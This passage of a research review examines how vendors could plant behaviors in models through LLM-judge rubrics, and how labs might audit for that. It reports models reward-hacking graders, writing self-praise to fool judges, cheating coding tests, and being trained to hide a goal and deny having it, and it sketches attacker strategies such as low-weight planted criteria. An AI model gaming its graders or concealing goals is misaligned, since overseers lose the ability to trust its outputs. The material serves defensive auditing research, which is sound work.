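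No one has shown the effect with a judge that applies a rubric. Kim and Choi used a standard training algorithm, but their judge had no criteria and gave no verdict. The reward was the probability the judge assigned to the text, which changes with every letter or digit and so can reflect a very faint preference. A judge that answers yes or no to seven criteria can give only a limited number of scores, and a faint preference would affect them only when it changed a borderline answer. Magistrali and colleagues came closest to testing written verdicts, using a judge that chose a letter, but it mostly failed to produce the effect.

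Long, realistic answers could change this result in either direction. They give a judge many more features to react to, but their differences in quality would outweigh a weak preference in most groups. The student models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the experiments don't show whether larger models would be more susceptible.

Developers who use a model's probabilities directly as the training signal have more reason to worry. Askin and colleagues note that pipelines increasingly include on-policy distillation, and the shift they report, from 6.7% to 67.2%, is far larger than any that a judge's overall score has produced. A tampered teacher is therefore a more plausible threat than a tampered judge, if the teacher shares the student's starting model.

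An explicit criterion looks like a much better way to plant a behavior through a grader than a hidden preference. The CHERRL policies learned six of eight visible features from a simple bonus, while the hidden preferences in these experiments barely changed what the students said. Hidden preferences are more likely to arise by accident. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama differed consistently in their values from those built on Gemma, and that these differences came from the base models.

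Kim and Choi suggest testing a judge before training by giving it a list of dispositions and their opposites, and measuring how each one affects its scores on the policy's answers. This works only for traits that someone thinks to list. Choosing a judge with a different base model from the policy is simpler and covers traits that nobody has thought of, but it would not stop the judge from applying a criterion planted in the rubric.

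## What real training runs show without an attacker

Labs and research groups have trained many models against graders that nobody tampered with, and some of those models picked up unwanted habits, the best documented of which involves goblins. A reward affects a policy the same way whether it is accidental or deliberate, so these accidents give a rough idea of what someone could plant on purpose.

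### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT used to let users choose a "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions described a playful mentor who enjoys how strange the world is, and a separate reward encouraged that style during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward also happened to favor metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, when it checked GPT-5.1's answers for verbal tics after users complained that the new model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

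A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which made mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The other third of the mentions came from conversations without that personality.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were. It also doesn't say whether the reward came from a judge with a rubric or from some other kind of reward model, so the case is evidence about graders in general.

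The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Labs often fine-tune a model on text that an earlier model wrote, which may also have spread the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

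OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave Codex an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

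About four months passed between the first measurement and the end of the Nerdy personality, and the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Finding the cause depended on favorable circumstances. The word was odd enough for users and employees to report, and it was easy to count. Its mentions clustered in one product feature, which pointed to one reward. OpenAI could also compare that reward's scores for different outputs on the same task.

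A lab that buys graders could run the same comparison for each vendor if it kept the vendors' scores separate, but someone would first have to suspect a particular feature. Mentions of a painkiller brand would be more like the frogs than the goblins, since most of them in medical answers would be legitimate.

### How far a habit spreads

The goblin case helped motivate a controlled study of when a habit stays in the setting where a model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on four behaviors, including mentioning goblins. They trained a separate copy of each model for each combination of behavior and system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question), using 15 prompts for a total of 120 copies. They then tested each copy under the other prompts.

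After training with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under other prompts. The habit spread much less when the training prompt was a distinctive persona called Playful Mentor, where the two rates differed by 61.9 percentage points. In general, the behavior spread less when the training prompt's effect on the model's internal activations differed more from the default prompt's effect. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

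Nerdy was also a distinctive persona, so these results suggest it should have contained the goblins fairly well. One possible reason it didn't is that the small models learned their habit by imitation, not from rewards. In the study's one reinforcement learning experiment, a policy learned to cheat a coding test, and it cheated about as often under a prompt that forbade cheating (53.6%) as under its training prompt (49.8%). Earlier training may matter too. When a model had already learned about goblins under the default prompt, goblin habits later trained under other prompts spread almost everywhere, and the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

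If a vendor's tasks look like ordinary requests, a behavior planted through them would probably show up well beyond those tasks. That suits someone who wants the behavior everywhere, but it is a problem for someone who wants to keep it hidden until a trigger appears, because users or employees could notice it whenever it occurs without the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues also contained unwanted habits by training the policy under a non-default prompt and penalizing it for moving away from its original answers under the default one. Cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. A lab could try this on purchased tasks by giving each vendor's tasks a distinctive prompt, though the penalty might also block some useful learning.

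The public only hears about habits that someone noticed, so known accidents are a biased sample. Mentioning goblins is about as conspicuous as a verbal habit can be, yet it lasted through several model releases. A less noticeable habit could presumably last longer. But the goblins were also mostly harmless, so developers had little reason to target them in safety training or look for them in safety tests. They would do both for a dangerous behavior. The case is therefore a reason to worry about a harmless-looking preference, such as one for a brand, but it is little evidence of whether a dangerous or triggered behavior would survive training and testing.

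### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

OpenAI's account omits most details of the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by a Scale AI team, gives many more. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science rubrics. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the policies' answers with the same rubrics. Their grades did not affect training.

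Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated how many of them the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

A rate of zero would mean that each new credit was accepted by at least one panel judge. The table shows this rate and the change in the answers' overall quality on a scale of 1 to 7. The quality ratings, apparently by GPT-5.4 alone, did not use the rubrics.

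| Training judge | Field | Judge's agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate during training | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

By the end of the runs with the weak judge, most of the apparent progress was false. Larger policies didn't help, since the rate also climbed by about 25 points in medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The results were less bad on HealthBench, which the team did not train on. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then slipped to 0.277. With the stronger judge, it finished at 0.316. Both judges are now old, and a current model would probably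 make fewer mistakes.

The team sorted 53,447 of these mistakes by type. In 36.0%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. So a vendor that doesn't know which judge will apply its rubrics can still guess what kinds of criteria the judge will be lenient about.

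A panel of three outside judges is a good check on a poisoned judge, because tampering with that judge would not affect the panel. The panel does not protect against a planted rubric criterion, because its judges would apply the criterion too and the exploitation rate would not change.

The team also developed a warning signal that takes less compute than the panel, but it has the same problem. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team measures how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. This measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. But it relies on the rubric to define a good answer, so a policy that absorbed a planted criterion would appear to be improving.

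To look for faults in the rubrics, the team had the panel compare the trained and untrained models with and without them. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Without them, it rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

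The rubrics' weighting probably explains much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Over the medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any category. The rubric writers wanted those disclaimers, but an attacker who made many rubrics reward a stock phrase could expect a similar result.

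In the comparison without rubrics, the judges had instructions to penalize padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which favored the untrained model. The result was closer on HealthBench prompts, where the untrained model won 407 of the 718 comparisons that did not end in a tie (57%). A comparison like this can show that training has made answers worse overall, but it would not detect a habit that doesn't affect quality.

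### Self-praise and padding

Policies can also learn to generate text telling the judge that they have done well. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prepared models at Meta in one of two ways before training them on science rubrics. Some models first imitated complete answers by a larger model that had seen the rubrics. The others wrote their own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word.

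After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers from a model prepared by imitation and 1.7% of those from a model prepared the other way. The flagged answers mentioned the rubric or described their own correctness, length or structure. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to ignore unsupported claims, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

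In one example, the models had to derive a formula in statistical physics. The first model wrote that it had provided the full derivation in at least 7,000 words and met the rubric, and it received a perfect score. The second model wrote out actual formulas and received 0.648.

The habit may have started with the larger model, whose instructions told it to maximize its rubric score. Some of its answers may have claimed to meet the criteria, and the smaller model would have copied those claims before the judge rewarded them. When the team removed the instruction in a separate run, the model learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content. In the CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues deliberately gave the judge a bias for policies to exploit, whereas Meta's judge was already easy to fool without a planted bias.

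A vendor that supplies example solutions along with its rubrics could cause the same thing deliberately. A lab can detect self-praise with a keyword search, as the Meta team did, but only if it knows which words to search for.

Padding is a more common side effect. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Qwen3-8B's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens during GRPO training. A reward that took length into account kept the average at 1,178 tokens with comparable or better results, so the improvement didn't require the extra length.

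The Chinese company MiniMax had the same problem while training a model it released. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the company's model judges favored long answers. The developers gave the judges more varied training data and examples designed to fool them, but checks made before training "frequently failed" to keep the bias from affecting the model being trained. So they monitored length throughout the run and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better. This suggests that a lab can't rely on a single test of a purchased judge. But MiniMax knew to watch for length, and a lab whose judge had a planted preference wouldn't know what to watch for.

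### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of each one at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion would not raise the score every time. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

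Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. In an ordinary medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

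Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, so dropping criteria only slowed the decline. Dropping similar criteria together worked somewhat better, because otherwise a near-duplicate often remained and rewarded the same trick. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

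Dropout might not help against a planted criterion, and could even strengthen it. In the earlier example, there are eight answers and a rubric with criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, plus a planted one worth 1. If four answers miss the 5-point criterion and one of the other four has the planted feature, the feature adds 0.35 to that answer's advantage with the full rubric.

The method always keeps at least three criteria, so here it would drop one of the four at random. If it drops the planted criterion, the feature adds nothing. If it drops the 5-point criterion, the answers tie on everything else and the feature adds 2.83. If it drops either of the other two, the feature still adds 0.35. The average gain is 0.88, about two and a half times the effect with the full rubric.

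When the answers already tie on every honest criterion, dropout helps a little, lowering the average from 2.83 to 2.12. Yang and colleagues show that dropout does not change the relative size of advantages on average, but that result applies before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A longer rubric would usually soften the effect, since the remaining honest criteria would still separate the answers. No one has tested dropout against a planted criterion, so a lab shouldn't assume it protects against one.

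### A disposition trained on purpose

The accidents mostly involve habits of style. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used graders to instill 15 desirable traits that are much broader, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They wrote criteria for these traits and had a language model invent conversations that tested them. These conversations replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data. For comparison, they trained a second model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

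The first model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests of safety and beneficial behavior, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model did significantly worse on three tests. In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one set of impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

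The experiment most relevant to implantation kept the same conversations and changed only the grader. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when the grader rewarded the chosen traits, and on none when it rewarded general helpfulness. The grader therefore caused the improvement, not the conversations alone.

A vendor that supplies 5% of a lab's tasks might have similar influence, and might affect the model's behavior on subjects that its tasks never cover. The lab might not notice the change in its ordinary tests either, since the model with the new traits scored 4.7 points higher than the other on a graduate-level science exam and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark.

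A harmful disposition could be harder to instill. OpenAI's recent models had already been improving on these traits, so the new criteria reinforced the rest of training, whereas a vendor's criteria rewarding deception would work against it. Those criteria would also have to describe the bad behavior in some form, so someone reading them could notice it. But Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also began to misbehave in many other ways. A vendor might therefore be able to cause a broader change by rewarding something that looks minor.

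With the new criteria, the model also refused more requests in everyday conversations, 2.7% compared with 1.5% for the other model. Greater caution doesn't explain most of the gains, since the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when neither model refused. But the increase shows that even a carefully written grader can change behavior its writers didn't mean to change.

The traits also seemed hard to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, which usually makes a model misbehave more generally. Its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They warn that training could also lock in undesirable dispositions. However, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, the resistance may come from that training in general rather than from the trait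 criteria.

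## Tests of whether auditors can find a bad criterion

A buyer can look for a planted criterion in the rubric before training, in the logs during training, or in the behavior of the finished model. Researchers have tested auditors at all three points. The best results so far come from the logs, but only the tests on finished models used flaws that someone had tried to hide.

### Why a sentence is harder to check than code

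Suppose a vendor with a stake in a diary app adds the criterion "Suggests keeping a written diary of symptoms", worth 1 point, to a medical rubric. If the grader were a program that searched each answer for the word "diary", an auditor could run it and know which answers earn the point. But the criterion is an English sentence, so a judge has to decide whether "note down when the rash gets worse" counts as a diary.

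Model judges often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. *Autorubric* had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 criteria to the work of three research systems, and they disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts. In 452 of those cases, Gemini gave credit and Claude did not. They agreed least on the criteria with the lowest weight, and someone planting a criterion would probably give it a low weight. A judge can also replace a criterion with its own standard. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gave credit for English because it matched the language of the user's prompt.

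A new version of the same judge can change the results again. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of 183 conference submissions by an older and a newer version of Claude Opus, and reviews of 60 by two versions of Gemini. The share of papers accepted was 52 percentage points lower with the newer Claude and 53 points lower with the newer Gemini, while rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. An auditor who counts how often the diary line earns its point is therefore measuring only one version of one judge.

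The other criteria in the rubric also affect the judge's verdicts. If one of them asks for clear next steps, the judge may credit the diary advice under both criteria, which makes the line worth more than its written weight. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on HealthBench criteria when a judge saw them one at a time and all together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of individual criteria, but the whole set of verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Repeating the same evaluation gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time, so the differences came from the other criteria, not chance. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria also had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests.

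An auditor who notices the diary line will also find a good reason for it, since doctors do recommend symptom diaries. Unrequested extras are also common in honest rubrics, as *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found for rubrics written by language models. The line would look suspicious only to someone who saw it in thousands of rubrics, including ones for broken bones and vaccine schedules. At one criterion a minute, reading the roughly 305,000 criteria behind *Rubrics as Rewards* would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work.

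### What a sample can miss

Most buyers will therefore check a sample. Suppose a buyer tests a rubric on 1,000 benchmark pairs and the judge agrees with the labels on 73% of them, about the rate that Ding and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback. The standard error is

√(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

If a new version of the rubric scores two points lower, the buyer can't tell that drop from noise. The buyer would need about 2,000 pairs to bring the standard error down to one point.

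The buyer can do better by running both versions on the same pairs and counting the verdicts that change. A two-point net loss would rarely arise by chance if 35 verdicts got worse and 15 got better, but it easily could if 110 got worse and 90 got better. Neither method would help much with the diary line, because it would seldom change which of two answers wins.

Reading a random sample of prompts and rubrics has a different weakness. If the diary line matters on 1 prompt in 500, the chance that 100 random prompts include none of those is

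(499/500)^100 = 0.82.

The check misses the line 82% of the time, however careful the readers are. A sample needs about 1,500 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one relevant prompt. If readers recognize the problem only half the time they see it, they need about 3,000 prompts for the same chance of catching it.

Rarity also hinders the attacker, because a policy learns slowly from a line that seldom earns it credit. An attacker who wants to teach a general habit has to put the line in many rubrics. A buyer could then find it by searching all the criteria for sentences that recur where they don't belong, which takes far less time than reading every criterion.

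### Before training: reading the rubric

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tested how well a model can spot a flawed rubric. The team, mostly at the data company Snorkel AI, took 60 rubrics written by human experts and damaged them in eight ways, such as deleting criteria, duplicating them or making them easy to exploit. They did not try to disguise the flaws, and in the main test they damaged about half the criteria in each rubric.

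Claude Opus 4.8 read each task's instructions and one version of its rubric, then named the type of flaw or answered that there was none. It answered correctly for 56.7% of the 540 rubrics. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and wrongly reported flaws in the rest. A buyer who used it to screen a delivery would have to review by hand nearly everything it flagged.

A simple statistical classifier identified the flaw 75.0% of the time. It used 17 measurements of each rubric, including how many of five simulated experts considered each criterion essential. The classifier had an easier task than Claude because it received the change in each measurement from the undamaged original, which Claude did not see, and never had to decide whether a rubric was sound. Still, the result suggests that a buyer with an earlier, trusted version of a rubric should compare the two versions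 instead of judging the new one alone.

A single planted line would be harder to find than damage to half the rubric. The simulated experts would probably call the diary advice inessential, but they would say the same of many legitimate optional criteria. An attacker could also merge the diary advice with an important criterion, as in "Advises seeing a doctor if the rash spreads, and keeping a written diary until then." When Aich and colleagues merged criteria, the average relevance score rose even though the rubrics had become worse.

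Tampering is even harder to notice when it changes a rubric's points but not its wording. Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to minor ones in 105 rubrics, and 16 of the 17 measurements did not change. A separate measurement, the correlation between a criterion's weight and the simulated experts' votes, fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the mildest level of damage. But it was already negative in 10 of the 48 undamaged rubrics for which the team could calculate it. Some of those cases may be due to chance or mistakes by the simulated experts, but strange weights still seem common enough in honest work to be only weak evidence of tampering.

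There is less evidence about human reviewers. In Ding and colleagues' blind comparisons, people tended to prefer the altered rubrics, but nobody had asked them to look for a slant. No published study seems to have measured how many planted criteria experts find when told that some rubrics contain one, though such a study would be cheap to run.

### During training: reading the logs

Wang and colleagues used their CHERRL runs to test whether detectors could tell when a policy had begun to exploit a judge. The detectors could see the prompts and answers from each training step, but not the clean reward, the bonus or any description of the favored feature. The features were not disguised in the answers. The bonus did not appear in the rubrics, so the setup resembles a tampered judge or scoring program more than a planted line of rubric text.

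The team's own detector was a language model that had access to the rubrics and total scores, with tools to open any step, count words, run its own code and keep track of hypotheses. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began. A simpler monitor used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, but received only three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It judged each step separately, with no tools or memory, though it could also read the policy's reasoning. The team also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, with four different models.

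The table shows the step at which each detector placed the onset. The reference is the onset that Wang and colleagues calculated from the hidden rewards.

| Run | Reference | Team's detector | Claude Code, range over four models | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 150–220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 383 | 121–437 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 463–490 | 332 |
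| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 68–101 | No alert |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | 93–110 | No alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 158–474 | No alert |

The team's detector found the habit in all six runs and placed the onset within 16 steps in five of them. The simple monitor missed it in all three medical runs, with or without access to the scores, probably because a warm closing line looks normal in any one medical answer. The line becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one, and a monitor that checks each step separately can't detect that pattern.

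Claude Code also raised an alert in every run, although some of its individual attempts did not. Being able to compare different stages of training therefore seems to matter more for detection than the special design of the team's detector, which mainly improved the timing. Both are affordable, at about five cents of computing per run for the team's detector and at most about $1.56 for Claude Code.

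The biggest gap in the evidence is how often the detectors raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues report no detector results for clean runs, or for the two runs in which the policy never learned the favored feature. The false-alarm rate matters because the detectors sometimes identified the wrong feature. In the run that rewarded a warm tone, the team's detector flagged padding with commentary about the answer, and a second version of it flagged growing length. Answers grow longer in many ordinary training runs, so a detector that flags growing length could raise false alarms.

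The detectors also worked on complete logs after training had ended, and the bonus was large. With a limited number of tool calls, the team's detector tended to detect a habit only late in the run, when it was already widespread. A line planted in the rubric might also be harder to catch because the detector would find the diary listed there and could reasonably treat it as something the developer wanted the policy to learn.

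The habits are easy to see once someone knows what to look for, so the hard part for an auditor is coming up with the right feature. Five members of the team independently labeled 120 answers from four of the runs as showing no sign, some sign or a dominant pattern of the rewarded feature. They knew the feature but not which stage of training each answer came from, and all five chose the same label for 85 of the answers.

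### After training: questioning the finished model

Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had trained the model on invented documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, and then trained it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

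Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that outsiders could study it. An automated interrogator could converse with the model and write the opening words of the model's replies. It drew out confessions before the final stage of training, which taught the model to resist such questions, but almost none afterward, even when it was given the secret. Two indirect methods, one of which had the model write the user's next message, had revealed something in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model but essentially failed on the replica.

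These tests measured whether the model would state its goal, which is a stricter test than a buyer needs. One of the supposed biases favored unnecessary decimals, and in one published conversation the model wrote that July has "31.0 days". Someone who read enough of its answers could notice the habit regardless of how the model described itself.

The team also found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. They found it using prompts from the model's training data, and it also responded to chemistry and technology. They didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the goal.

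In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested several reviewers on the same replica. Half the answers the reviewers checked exploited a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The replica reviewing its own answers | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the answers | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The replica with an added "honest persona" | 96.6% | 4.7% |

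The honest persona is a small set of extra weights, trained to review an answer using the model's own internal state. A lab could add one to any model it owns. Each figure comes from the best of several review prompts. The second row suggests that the biases can be detected from the answers alone, although Dietz and colleagues describe them as undetectable that way. If an ordinary model flags nearly half the biased answers and almost none of the clean ones, a lab that reviews a few dozen answers has a good chance of noticing a problem. Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for reviewing its answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that even the ordinary Llama model gives unreliable answers about its own hidden goals and training.

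Anthropic later built an automated investigator with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability. The company's post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator won the original game 42% of the time. DAIR.AI's summary gives 13% under standard settings, so the higher figure presumably required a more generous setup.

*AuditBench* covers many more behaviors. It trains Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 habits, such as flattery or deference to users, and then to deny having it. Training each habit in four ways gives 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and then make ten guesses. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which had a helper model write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A current auditor would probably do better, because Haiku 4.5 is small and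 fairly old and wrote only 25,000 tokens per investigation.

The success rate depended heavily on how often the behavior appeared. The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which showed up in ordinary answers, but it identified deference to users in only 17 of 64 attempts. Some of the failures may have occurred because the behavior was too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's models against an unaltered Qwen3-14B, and only seven showed their supposed behavior strongly enough to pass. Success also depended on how the model had learned the behavior. The best tool worked more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behavior, but it helped much less on models that had learned from examples of it. A policy that learns a behavior from rewards is probably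 more like the models that learned from examples.

The diary habit would be easier to uncover than these behaviors in one respect, because a vendor's rubric would not normally train the policy to deny it. But all these auditors knew there was something to find. A lab checking a new model does not know this, and it is much less likely to notice advice to keep a diary than flattery or a statement that July has 31.0 days.

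### What a buyer can do

A buyer can avoid a poisoned judge by running its own, and if that judge has a different base model from the policy, this blocks most of the faint preferences that can pass through scores alone. The buyer can also have the judge score each criterion in a separate call, so that the diary line can't influence the verdicts on other criteria. Separate calls cost more, and the line would still earn its own point.

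There is strong evidence for keeping the same judge version, at least as a way to keep scores comparable. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three open judges with their successors and kept the rubric the same. The newer version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. If scores bunched together like this in GRPO training, a separately scored planted point would often decide the update.

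Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before relying on it. The test checks whether the scores have bunched together, whether the ranking has changed by more than it does between repeated runs, and whether the scores have only moved up or down. They chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the test gave the right diagnosis on two later pairs of commercial models.

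Keeping the same version of an open model is easy, because the buyer has the weights. It can be harder with a commercial model, since *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that some model names are aliases that a company can point to a different model. The study rescored the same 12 essays at three points during data collection, and the results refuted its hypothesis of silent drift, so the risk may be small over a short period. A buyer should also record the judge prompt, since *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change by telling the same model to be strict.

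Recording who changed each criterion has the weakest direct evidence, because nobody seems to have tested whether such records expose a planted line. But if one contractor wrote 1% of the rubrics and 60% of the lines about diaries, a simple count by author would show it. Records also let a reviewer compare a criterion with its earlier version. Aich and colleagues gave their classifier the earlier version but not their model reviewer.

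Such records could come from a review process like the one used for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026). A model flagged possible problems in each criterion, an expert decided whether to keep, rewrite, split, merge or delete it, and a second reviewer checked the result. Rubrics usually went through this two or three times. A buyer who saved each decision with a name and a date would have a complete history with little extra work. But the process is meant to improve quality, and the diary line could pass every round because it is clear and easy to verify.

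Rescoring answers with an independent rubric is the only one of these measures that could reveal the diary line's effect without anyone first suspecting it, but the independent rubric has to be good. *RubricBench* (2026) measured how often judges picked the better of two answers. The best setups were right a little under 60% of the time with rubrics the models wrote themselves, and about 85% of the time with human-written rubrics. Two model-written rubrics may also disagree even when nobody has planted a criterion in either. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that rubrics from different models vary widely.

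A buyer who compares only average scores would probably miss a small planted criterion. If the diary line is worth 1 point out of 11, the vendor's average score can rise by at most 0.09 relative to the independent one, even if the habit spreads from no answers to all of them. Wang and colleagues used gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 to mark the start of much larger bonuses, and their clean judge differed from human scorers by about as much. The buyer would learn more by sorting individual answers by the difference between their two scores and looking for words or advice that are more common among those with the largest gaps. A few hundred prompts with human-written rubrics would be enough to start, as long as the vendor did not write them.
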